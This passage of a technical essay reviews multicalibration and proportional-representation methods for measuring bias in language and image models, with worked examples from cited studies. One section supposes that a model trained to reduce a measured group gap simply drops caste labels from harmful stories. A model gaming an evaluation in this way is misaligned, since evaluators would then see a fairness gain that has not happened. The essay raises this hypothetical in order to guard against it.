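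Small groups also often get a weaker guarantee. Detommaso and colleagues allow each group an average squared calibration error of α divided by the group's share of cases. With α at 0.001, scores can be off by about 4.5 percentage points for a group that makes up half the cases, and by about 32 points for one that makes up 1%. Himmelreich and colleagues' objection to weighting gaps by group size applies here too.

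### What a story lacks

An evaluator can't run this algorithm on stories about surgeons, because step 1 compares the scores with outcomes, and an invented surgeon has none.

A language model's training does provide an outcome, which is the next word in the training text. But a model perfectly calibrated on that outcome in every group would portray surgeons as men exactly as often as its training text does, so the guarantee would preserve the stereotype. An evaluator could instead choose a reference distribution of group shares to treat as correct, but no single story would be an error under it.

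Researchers have adapted the method to text in two ways. Some calibrate a score for a finished text, such as the chance that a claim in it is true. Others use no outcome and compare the model's word probabilities after different prompts.

### Confidence scores for answers and biographies

Detommaso and colleagues calibrated the probability that a model's answer to a question is correct. To get a starting score, they asked a model whether the answer was true or false and compared the probabilities of those two words. They formed some groups by clustering similar prompts and others by having a model answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the prompt was about mathematics. None of the groups was demographic. The groups could overlap, and the system only had to be able to tell which groups a new prompt and answer belonged to.

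The experiments covered four open models, including Mistral 7B, on six sets of questions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the best repair algorithm reduced the mean squared error of the scores from 0.305 to 0.225, while ordinary calibration, which ignores groups, reduced it to 0.228. For law questions, the typical calibration error fell from about 36 percentage points to 9 with the repair algorithm and to 10 with ordinary calibration. Most of the improvement was therefore achievable without using groups. The original repair algorithm did worse than ordinary calibration on most of the datasets because it fitted noise in small slices of the data. The improved version works on larger slices and stops when it no longer improves results on a separate sample.

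Groups made much more difference in a study of text about people. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, had Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B write biographies of 8,541 people who appear in, or in connection with, real Google queries. A language model split each biography into claims and checked them, and the researchers then calibrated the probability that each claim was true. They defined prompt-side groups using attributes from Wikidata, a public database, such as gender, nationality, whether the person plays professional sport, and how many facts Wikidata holds about them. Single attributes and pairs of attributes gave 77 overlapping groups.

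The table shows typical calibration errors for the Llama biographies, calculated as the square roots of the published squared errors. Each claim's starting score was the share of repeated biographies that contained it.

| Method | All claims | Worst of the 77 groups |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 57 points | 65 points |
| Ordinary calibration by regression | 1.5 points | 24 points |
| Repair algorithm with groups | 1.9 points | 12 points |
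| Regression that includes group membership | 1.2 points | 8 points |

Ordinary calibration did not solve the problem, though an evaluator who looked only at the first column would conclude that it had. The groups that gained most from the repair algorithm all consisted of people with few facts in Wikidata. For women with few facts there, the typical error was about 20 points with a simple method that ignores groups and about 6 with the repair algorithm. The models were small and are now old, so the sizes of these errors are weak evidence about current systems. The contrast between the columns is likely to last longer, because less-known people will always be a small part of the average.

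Liu and Wu also tried removing doubtful claims from each biography until everything left was true with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Methods that ignored groups met the target overall but missed it by an average of up to 10 points across groups. Including the groups reduced that error, though not as much as for individual claims, and made results slightly worse for a few groups. For women in Mistral's biographies, for example, the distance from a 90% target rose from 1.4 to 1.9 points.

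Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. In the newest work, *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) used those steps to define extra groups. A second model read each reasoning trace and answered ten questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or corrected an earlier claim. The other groups were topics, found by clustering the questions the first model was asked.

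Calibration errors in different groups can cancel out in the average. Among computer-security questions where Qwen3-8B's answers had a calibrated confidence of 70% to 80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%. But answers whose reasoning seriously considered several options were right only 50.0% of the time, while the rest were right 90.6% of the time. Across four sets of questions, grouping answers by reasoning as well as topic lowered the Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities) by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with grouping by topic alone.

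Adding groups doesn't always improve a predictor. Fedorova and colleagues prove that extra groups can lower the error only if they reveal mistakes that the existing groups miss, and they give an example in which such a group still makes the predictor worse. When they added the reasoning groups on one set of trivia questions, the typical error in the worst topic rose from 21 to 26 points, though the difference was within the margin of error. The corrections also don't carry over reliably to new material. A predictor calibrated on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, did worse on MMLU than the uncorrected scores.

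#### What a calibrated score says about fairness

Calibrated scores show readers how reliable a model is for each group, but they don't make it equally reliable for all groups. Suppose that 90% of a model's claims about Brahmin politicians are true, compared with 60% of its claims about Dalit politicians. If the model gives each claim about a Brahmin politician a score of 0.9 and each claim about a Dalit politician a score of 0.6, its scores are perfectly multicalibrated. The scores usefully warn readers to be more careful with the Dalit politicians' biographies, but those biographies still contain four times as many errors per claim.

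The method can help more directly when the score is an automatic label for an outcome. For example, a model might estimate the probability that a letter portrays an applicant as a leader, with human readers' judgement as the correct answer. If the estimates are multiaccurate for two groups, each group's average is within α of the average the readers would have given, so the measured gap between the groups is off by at most 2α, even if many individual estimates are wrong. Multiaccuracy would therefore prevent the false gaps that arise when a name or dialect skews the model's labels, as long as the evaluator lists those groups and has enough human labels for each. Ordinary calibration does not guarantee this, because it lets errors in one group offset errors in another.

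None of the three studies tested this use. The closest was an extra experiment in which Fedorova and colleagues predicted whether people would label a chatbot's reply unsafe. Using their full set of reasoning groups lowered the Brier score from 0.107 to 0.102 but increased the error in the worst topic. An evaluator using the method to assess fairness would have to check every protected group separately rather than rely on the overall score.

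### Constraining the word probabilities

Zhang, Roth and Zhang (2024), in *Fair Risk Control*, found a way to apply the repair algorithm without a correct answer. A language model responds to a prompt *x* with a probability for every word in its vocabulary, so *f*(*x*) becomes a long list of numbers. Their generalised version of multicalibration requires

E[⟨*s*, *g*⟩] ≤ α for every *g* in a chosen collection

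where *s* is a list that measures how far each number is from where it should be, and *g* is a list that picks out a group of prompts and a set of words. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. If there is only one number, *s* is *f*(*x*) − *y* and *g* marks membership of a group, the condition is multiaccuracy again. Each *g* appears in the collection with a plus and a minus sign, so the condition limits errors in both directions.

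For text, they set *s* to *f*(*x*) minus the average of *f* over all prompts. The outcome *y* has disappeared, and the model's own average has taken its place. For a group of prompts *A* and a word list *U*, the condition becomes

share of prompts in *A* × |*P*(word in *U* | prompt in *A*) − *P*(word in *U*)| ≤ α

Their small example has prompts with "he" or "she" and a vocabulary of "lawyer", "doctor", "dream" and "nurse". One word list contains "lawyer" and "doctor", and the other contains "nurse". "Dream" is on neither list, so its probability may differ between the "he" and "she" prompts.

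The algorithm finds a violated condition, moves the probabilities a small step to reduce the violation, and then replaces the result with the nearest valid set of probabilities, which must add up to 1. Suppose half the prompts are about men, and "lawyer" and "doctor" together have a probability of 50% after those prompts and 30% after prompts about women. The overall figure is 40%, so the left side of the condition is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 for each group. After prompts about men, the algorithm subtracts 4 percentage points from each of the two words. The probabilities are then 8 points short of 100%, so it adds 2 points to each of the four words, "lawyer", "doctor", "nurse" and "dream". The total for "lawyer" and "doctor" falls from 50% to 46%, which lowers the left side of the condition to 0.04, and the algorithm repeats the step.

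Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of steps is at most of the order of *B*/α², where *B* is the number of words in the longest list and α is the tolerance. Halving the tolerance therefore quadruples the bound. The argument resembles the one for ordinary repairs. Each step reduces the average squared distance between the probabilities after each prompt and the overall average by at least a fixed amount, and that distance can't go below zero.

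#### Results with BERT

The experiment used BERT, a 2018 model that fills in a missing word in a sentence and does not write stories. The prompts included real sentences from articles and templates such as "The woman worked as ...". They were divided into two groups, one with words for women and one with words for men, and there were six word lists. The tolerance was 0.002. The table gives the left side of the condition, averaged over ten runs.

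| Word list | Prompts about women, before and after | Prompts about men, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male jobs | 0.0031, 0.0025 | 0.0025, 0.0018 |
| Stereotypically female jobs | 0.0004, 0.0004 | 0.0004, 0.0004 |
| Stereotypically male adjectives | 0.0003, 0.0003 | 0.0004, 0.0005 |
| Stereotypically female adjectives | 0.0017, 0.0012 | 0.0019, 0.0018 |
| Pleasant words | 0.0034, 0.0027 | 0.0026, 0.0031 |
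| Unpleasant words | 0.0004, 0.0004 | 0.0005, 0.0004 |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a significant improvement, and the results they plot in the main part of the paper stay below the tolerance of 0.002. But of the twelve averages, only six fell. Four stayed the same, two rose, and three were still above the tolerance. Only one change, for female adjectives after prompts about women, was larger than the variation from run to run. The model's ability to predict missing words was practically unchanged. These results don't contradict the theorem, which applies to the prompts on which the algorithm runs, or to enough new ones like them. They show how hard it is to reach a tolerance of 0.002 with limited data.

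#### From one word to a story

A condition on single words can be too weak for a story. With equal numbers of prompts about women and men, a tolerance of 0.002 lets the chance of a word from the list differ by up to 0.8 percentage points between the two groups. If the chance differed by that much at every word, a 250-word story about a man could contain two more words such as "lawyer" or "surgeon" than one about a woman. The model could also express the stereotype in words that are not on any list, or through the plot, for example by having the man operate and the woman assist.

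Weighting by share again works against small groups. If 2% of prompts mention a Dalit person, the same tolerance allows a difference of 10 points from the average, which most word lists would never reach. An evaluator could avoid this by generating equal numbers of prompts for each group, or by multiplying each group's tolerance by its share of the prompts, but this would require more data and more steps.

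Equal word probabilities are also not always desirable. A model should be more likely to write "pregnant" after "she" than after "he", and more likely to write "mosque" after a sentence about a Muslim family. Choosing the word lists takes the same kind of judgement as choosing the groups.

### Can a rich class of groups replace a list?

All this still requires a list of groups, and earlier sections showed how much a list can leave out. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose an approach that seems to avoid this problem. They choose a class of computations, such as all combinations of four attributes or all small decision trees, and require calibration in every group that a computation in the class can identify. They call these groups computationally identifiable. They can include groups that nobody has thought of, and the computations don't have to use a protected trait. At its broadest, the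 class covers every group that an efficient program could find in the data.

For generated text, the first difficulty is that a program can identify groups only from information in its input. A Dalit user and a Brahmin user may send a chatbot the same request for a cover letter, and any function of the prompt gives the same output for both. Suppose recruiters approve 60% of the letters that Dalit users send and 80% of those that Brahmin users send. A score of 0.7 is then correct for every group that can be identified from the prompts, however rich the class is, but it is ten percentage points too high for Dalit users and ten too low for Brahmin users. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that it is worst when the data contain few attributes.

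The limit matters in practice because real conversations reveal little about the people in them. In the conversations that Neplenbroek and colleagues studied, a rich class would protect gender and English proficiency, because they leave traces in the text, but would probably do little for the other five traits. An evaluator who needs those traits has to ask people about them, as in any other audit.

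Calibrating across a rich class of groups also does not correct biased outcome labels. If recruiters approve fewer letters from Dalit applicants out of prejudice, a calibrated predictor will predict those lower approval rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say their method addresses discrimination that enters while a predictor learns from data, not unfairness in the data themselves. They suggest that some situations call for an additional, deliberate correction.

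The guarantee still depends on a choice of groups, because someone decides which attributes the computations can use and how large a group must be to be covered. In the experiments on text, researchers chose the groups directly, through Wikidata attributes, diagnostic questions or clusters. Clustering comes closest to finding groups without naming them first, but a cluster of similar prompts may have nothing to do with a protected trait. An audit report also has to name the groups, because a finding that a model does badly on "cluster 17" is little use to hijras or anyone else who wants to know whether the model treats them fairly.

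#### When the model decides who is in the group

When the prompt determines the group, membership is fixed before the model writes, so no repair can change it. Membership is also fixed when the evaluator calibrates a score for finished texts. Fedorova and colleagues read group membership from the model's own reasoning, which is safe because they change only the score, not the model or its text. They also never use the calibrated scores as a training reward, so the model has no incentive to change how it reasons.

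The situation is different if the repair changes the model that writes the stories and the evaluator identifies the groups from those stories. Suppose a model writes 100 stories about surgeons. In 20 of them the surgeon is Dalit, and 10 of those (50%) contain a harmful portrayal. Of the other 80 stories, 24 (30%) do. The model could now leave out any mention of caste in five of the harmful stories about Dalit surgeons and change nothing else.

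| | Dalit surgeons | Harmful portrayals | All other surgeons | Harmful portrayals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 10 (50%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| After | 15 | 5 (33%) | 85 | 29 (34%) |

The gap has disappeared, but there are still 34 harmful portrayals, and the model has removed a quarter of its Dalit surgeons. Any training that rewards a small gap between the labelled groups can cause this without anyone intending it, because dropping a label is easier than writing a better character.

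Zhang and colleagues' proof allows *g* to depend on the model's output as well as the prompt. But the guarantee then applies to whichever characters are in the group when the algorithm stops, and they may not be the ones the evaluator set out to protect. An evaluator can guard against this by naming the group in the prompt, so that the model can't remove a character from the group without contradicting the prompt. If the prompts have to stay open, the evaluator should record the number of characters in each group and in the unknown class before and after the repair, and have readers compare the portrayals in stories whose labels have changed.

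## Proportional representation of overlapping groups

A score can be calibrated for every group on a list even if the model rarely writes about some of them. Proportional representation means that each group's share of the output is close to a target share, however much the groups overlap. Checking this requires someone to choose the target shares, but it doesn't require a correct answer for each story.

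### The largest gap on a list

Oesterling, Verdun and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval*, proposed such a measure for image search. For *k* results and a list *C* of groups, it is

MPR = max over *a* in *C* of |(1/*k*) Σ *g*ₐ(*x*ᵢ) − *Q*(*a*)|

where *Q*(*a*) is the group's share of the reference distribution. If each group function is 0 or 1, MPR is the largest gap between any listed group's share of the output and its target. (Oesterling and colleagues often use −1 and 1 instead, which doubles every gap.)

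Suppose a model's stories have 100 characters, of whom 80 are Hindu, 14 are Muslim and 6 are of other religions. Half of the characters are women, and all these shares match the reference. If the list of groups contains only religions and genders, MPR is zero even if all 14 Muslims are men and the reference has 7% Muslim women. Adding combinations of religion and gender to the list would raise MPR to 7 points.

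The idea of checking a large class of overlapping groups comes from work on multicalibration, which requires predictions to be right within each group. MPR only compares groups' shares and involves no predictions.

Multi-group proportional representation (MPR) gives little weight to small groups because it measures gaps in percentage points. If a group makes up 2% of the reference and is absent from the output, the gap is only 2 points. The representation ratio, which divides a group's share of the output by its share of the reference, would be zero for that group, so an evaluator should report both measures.

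Oesterling and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that picks a representative set of search results. It starts with the images most similar to the query, finds the group whose share is furthest from its target, adds a limit on that gap and searches again. In one test, they ran ten occupation queries with 50 results each, aiming for equal shares of two genders and five racial groups, so each combination of gender and race should have made up 10% of the results. Ordinary search returned 21.2% Indian men and 2.8% Indian women. The algorithm returned exactly 50% women and 20% from each racial group, but the combinations still ranged from 7.0% for Asian women to 13.0% for Asian men. This is probably because the main experiments used linear functions, which add up a person's traits and can't isolate a combination of them.

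### Estimating the shares

An evaluator can take *Q*(*a*) for a few broad groups from a census table. Published tables seldom cover combinations such as disabled Muslim women over 60, so Oesterling and colleagues estimate the shares from a curated reference set, a sample of records from the target population. They used FairFace, a collection of photographs balanced by race, gender and age.

The reference set has to be larger when the class of groups is richer. Their formula requires roughly

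*m* ≥ 32*V*/ε²

records, plus a smaller term that grows slowly with the number of queries. *V* is the VC dimension, the largest number of items that the class can divide in every possible way, and ε is the tolerance on the scale from −1 to 1. With *V* = 10 and a tolerance of 5 percentage points (ε = 0.1), that is 32,000 records. They describe such bounds as conservative. Their proof also drops a logarithmic term, so the formula is a better guide to how the requirement grows than to the exact number.

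The sample of output also adds noise, and taking the largest gap selects for it. Suppose a model gives equal shares to all 2,592 subgroups in the earlier European example, and an evaluator collects 100 stories with one main character each. The characters belong to at most 100 subgroups. If the class includes every union of subgroups, one union contains all the characters in the sample but less than 4% of the reference. MPR is then at least 96 points, even though the model is perfectly representative. The evaluator can avoid this by using a simpler class, or by finding the worst group in half of the stories and measuring its gap in the other half.

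### From image search to image generation

In *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) applied the measure to image-generating models. They typically generated 1,000 images for a prompt such as "a portrait photo of a CEO" and used classifiers to label gender, age (under 40 or not) and race (seven groups). They defined the class of groups with decision trees, which split people by one trait after another. With a tree of depth three, the evaluator finds the three yes-or-no traits whose combinations differ most from the reference.

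The trees also show which groups account for a gap. Across the models, the trait that stood out was usually "white" for the prompt "attractive" and "Black" for "thug". Four newer image models were about as far from the reference as the older ones, though all the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

Jung and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, to reduce the largest gap. Correcting one gap at a time did not work well, because the model could lose its progress on gender while improving on race. They therefore kept the 32 most recent problem groups in memory and penalised all of them together. The table gives average scores for seven occupations.

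| Method | Gender only | Gender, age and race |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.18 | 1.89 |
| FairDiffusion, set to balance gender | 0.27 | 1.32 |
| ITI-GEN, set to balance all three traits | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Training on the largest gaps | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Scores above 1 can't be gaps between shares, so only the comparisons between methods are informative. FairDiffusion removed most of the gender gap but left a large gap when age and race were included. The new method did best on both measures, and its images matched their prompts almost as well as the original model's. However, it had an advantage because it was trained on the same measure that Jung and colleagues used to judge it. The race classifier was also only 77% accurate on FairFace's test photographs, compared with 98% for gender and 95% for age.

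### What would have to change for stories

For stories, the group functions have to infer religion or caste from the text, and their errors distort the measured gap. If 5% of a model's characters are Muslim, compared with 14% of people in the census, a labeller with the same error rates as in the earlier Dalit example (sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.95) would give a gap of about 5 points instead of 9.

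If the reference is a set of human-written stories, the evaluator can run the same labeller on both sets. When its error rates are the same for both,

measured gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

which is 0.75 × 9, or 6.75 points, and dividing by 0.75 recovers the true gap. But a labeller may well find human stories harder to read than a model's. Correcting the output count with human labels and comparing it with the census is safer. The correction has to come before the evaluator looks for the largest gap, because otherwise the worst group may simply be the one with the worst labels.

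Many characters also have no stated religion, and a census has no matching category. The evaluator can again get a range by counting them all as Hindu and then all as non-Hindu, but if half the characters have no stated religion, the range may be too wide to show whether Hindus are over-represented. Prompts about weddings or funerals would narrow the range.

Characters in a story are often relatives who share a religion, so they are not independent observations. MPR allows any numerical function, so each story can be treated as one observation, with *g*ₐ as the fraction of its characters who belong to the group.

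A search engine can balance the 50 pictures on a page, but a chatbot usually writes one story for one user, and a single story can't reflect a proportion such as 14% Muslim. Such proportions exist only across many requests, so an evaluator can measure them, but an individual reader may never notice them.

### Choosing the reference distribution

The same output can be close to one reference and far from another. Suppose 90% of a model's characters are Hindu, 5% are Muslim and 5% belong to other religions. The census shares in the table are rounded, and the last two references are invented.

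| Reference | Hindu, Muslim, other | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Indian census | 80%, 14%, 6% | 10 points |
| Equal shares | 33%, 33%, 33% | 57 points |
| Training text | 93%, 2%, 5% | 3 points |
| The town where the story is set | 45%, 50%, 5% | 45 points |

An evaluator with a tolerance of 10 percentage points would pass the model when comparing it with the census or the training text, but fail it when comparing it with either of the other two. The evaluator couldn't tell from the percentages which verdict is right.

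A census reference is easy to explain, and no group can accuse the evaluator of inventing its share. But censuses omit some groups, as India's has omitted most castes, and the evaluator must decide which country's population to use. Population shares also differ from shares within an occupation. Oesterling and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which women were 10% of Google's top 100 image results for "CEO" but 28% of US chief executives, so results that matched the occupation would still be 72% men.

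Equal shares do not copy past exclusion, and they give small groups enough characters for an evaluator to compare how the model treats them. But they depend on how the evaluator divides people into groups. If "other" becomes Christian, Sikh, Buddhist and Jain, the target for Hindus falls from 33% to 17%, and the gap grows from 57 points to 73. Splitting another category doesn't change the census share for Hindus. With thousands of jatis on the list, equal shares would produce stories in which few Indians would recognise their country.

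Comparing the output with the training text shows whether the model has made an imbalance worse, which helps a developer decide whether to fix the model or the data. The training text is a poor target unless somebody has curated it, because a model would meet the target by reproducing whatever imbalance the text contains. Outsiders usually can't make the comparison, since most companies keep their training data secret.

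A context-specific reference changes with the prompt. Google's Gemini drew criticism in 2024 for racially diverse pictures of German soldiers in 1943, which would have scored well against a fixed reference. Jung and colleagues tested a prompt for a programmer of the ENIAC, an early computer programmed by six women. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.40 and FairDiffusion 0.03 when measured against equal shares. The scores rose to 0.69 and 0.32 when measured against Google's top 100 images for the same prompt, because an even split has too few women to match those images.

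Finding a suitable reference for every context is difficult. Jung and colleagues describe theirs as women-only, but the Google images showed mostly women. An all-female reference would have raised the first score by at least 0.5 instead of 0.29. Other researchers have also found image search to be biased. Even accurate figures can be a bad target. Most of India's sewer workers are Dalits, so a model would score well against a reference taken from the workforce by making nearly every fictional sewer worker a Dalit.

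The census seems the best default reference for open prompts about ordinary life, and equal shares seem best reserved for tests of treatment, where the evaluator names the group in the prompt. A context-specific reference is justified when the prompt specifies a time or place and good figures exist for it. Oesterling and colleagues recommend involving affected people in choosing the reference. Evaluators should also publish each group's share of the outputs, so that readers who prefer a different reference can calculate the gap.

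### Generating new text in proportion

Oesterling and colleagues' algorithm selects from images that already exist. Peale, Raman and Reingold (2025), in *Representative Language Generation*, study whether a system can produce new text in proportion. They use a mathematical model that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024, in which a "language" is an infinite set of valid strings, such as all valid pieces of Java code. It works as a game:

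1. An opponent secretly picks a language from a known list.
2. The opponent reveals strings from it one at a time, in any order, and eventually reveals them all.
3. After each string, the generator gives a probability distribution for its next output.
4. At every step, the probability of each group must be within α of that group's share of the distinct strings seen so far.
5. From some finite step onwards, every possible output must be a valid string that has not yet appeared.

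Suppose that of the first 100 distinct stories, 80 are about Hindus, 14 are about Muslims and 6 are about others. With α at 5 points, the probability that the next story is about Muslims must be between 9% and 19%. Without the fourth condition, a generator could go on writing only about Hindus. It could meet that condition by repeating old stories in the right proportions, but it would then break the fifth.

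Whether a generator can meet both conditions depends on how soon its outputs have to be valid. "Uniform" generation requires valid outputs after a fixed number of examples, which is the same for every language on the list. "Non-uniform" generation lets that number depend on the language but not on the order of the examples. Generation "in the limit" lets it depend on both.

| Languages on the list | Groups | What Peale and colleagues prove |
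|---|---|---|
| Finitely many | Finitely many, no overlap | Uniform generation is always possible |
| Countably many | Finitely many, no overlap | Non-uniform generation is always possible |
| Countably many | Countably many, overlapping, with a condition | Generation in the limit is always possible |

A set is countable if its members can be put in a numbered list, even an endless one.

#### Where it fails

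Requiring representation can make uniform generation impossible even with only two groups. In Peale and colleagues' example, every language contains zero, all the negative whole numbers, and some set of positive ones that is hard to work out. A generator that doesn't have to represent groups can always output a new negative number. If positive and negative numbers are the two groups and the opponent has shown only positive ones, the generator has to produce positive numbers too, and no fixed number of examples is enough for every language. It can still succeed in the non-uniform sense, where the number of examples needed can depend on the language.

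To check the condition for countably many overlapping groups, the evaluator finds every combination of groups that contains only finitely many valid strings and adds up the number of strings in each. The total must be finite. Any finite collection of groups meets this condition, but an infinite one may not. Suppose the groups contain 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on strings, and the opponent reveals them one group at a time. Each time the opponent finishes a group, that group makes up more than half of the data but has no new strings left. The generator must then repeat an old string or leave out the largest group, and this happens after every group.

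The last negative result concerns what a generator can compute when it can only check whether a particular string is valid or belongs to a particular group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that, without groups, a finite number of validity checks at each step is enough for generation in the limit. Peale and colleagues prove that if α is below one half, no deterministic algorithm limited to these checks works for every case with a single language and two groups. The opponent can put every new string that the generator checks into group 2, while at least half of the revealed strings come from group 1. The generator then never finds an unused string confirmed to be valid and in group 1, and no finite number of checks can show whether group 1 has any valid strings left.

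#### How many examples it takes

In *Pareto-optimal Non-uniform Language Generation* (October 2025), Charikar and Pabbaraju study how quickly a non-uniform generator can succeed. No algorithm is fastest for every language, since an algorithm can favor one language from the start and be slower on the others. They therefore look for Pareto-optimal algorithms, which can't be made faster for one language without becoming slower for another.

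Their method keeps the languages in sorted order and inserts new ones into it. It can reach Pareto-optimal times for any finite number of languages at the start of the list. With small changes, it can do the same for representative generation with finitely many groups that don't overlap. They also give a condition under which the times are optimal for the whole list.

A group is scarce if it has no new string that is valid in every language the algorithm is still considering. The algorithm gives such a group a probability of zero and divides its share equally among the other groups, provided the share is no more than α and the others don't gain too much. If α is 5 percentage points, a group with 4% of the data could disappear from the output without violating the guarantee.

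### What the theorems mean for real models

The positive results show that, with finitely many groups, matching group shares is compatible in principle with producing valid new text, so a developer can't argue that proportional output is logically impossible. The negative results are weaker evidence about real models than they may seem, because they rely on groups whose valid strings might run out. The number of different stories about Muslim surgeons, for example, has no limit. Peale and colleagues note that if every group has either no valid strings or infinitely many, simple questions about membership are enough again, at least for groups that don't overlap.

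The theorems also assume much that developers don't have. The generator is given a list of languages that includes the true one, every example is valid, and it can determine exactly which groups each string belongs to. Each distinct string counts once, whereas a story copied across a thousand websites may influence a real model far more than one that appears once. The groups never change, and the results concern algorithms built for the game, not models trained to predict the next word. The finite number of examples required can also be impractically large, and *Language Generation* (2025) examines how many are needed for several standard classes of languages.

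The main theorems also treat the output as one stream, with no prompts. A model could portray women and men about equally often overall while making every surgeon a man and every nurse a woman. Measuring MPR separately for each prompt avoids this problem.

Matching shares also does not constrain how characters are portrayed, so a model could match the census and still make every Muslim character a criminal. An evaluator could add a group such as "Muslim characters who are criminals" to the list, because MPR accepts any function of the text. But the evaluator would then need a target for how often Muslim characters should be criminals, and a census does not provide one. Comparing how often Muslim and Hindu characters are criminals does not require a target.
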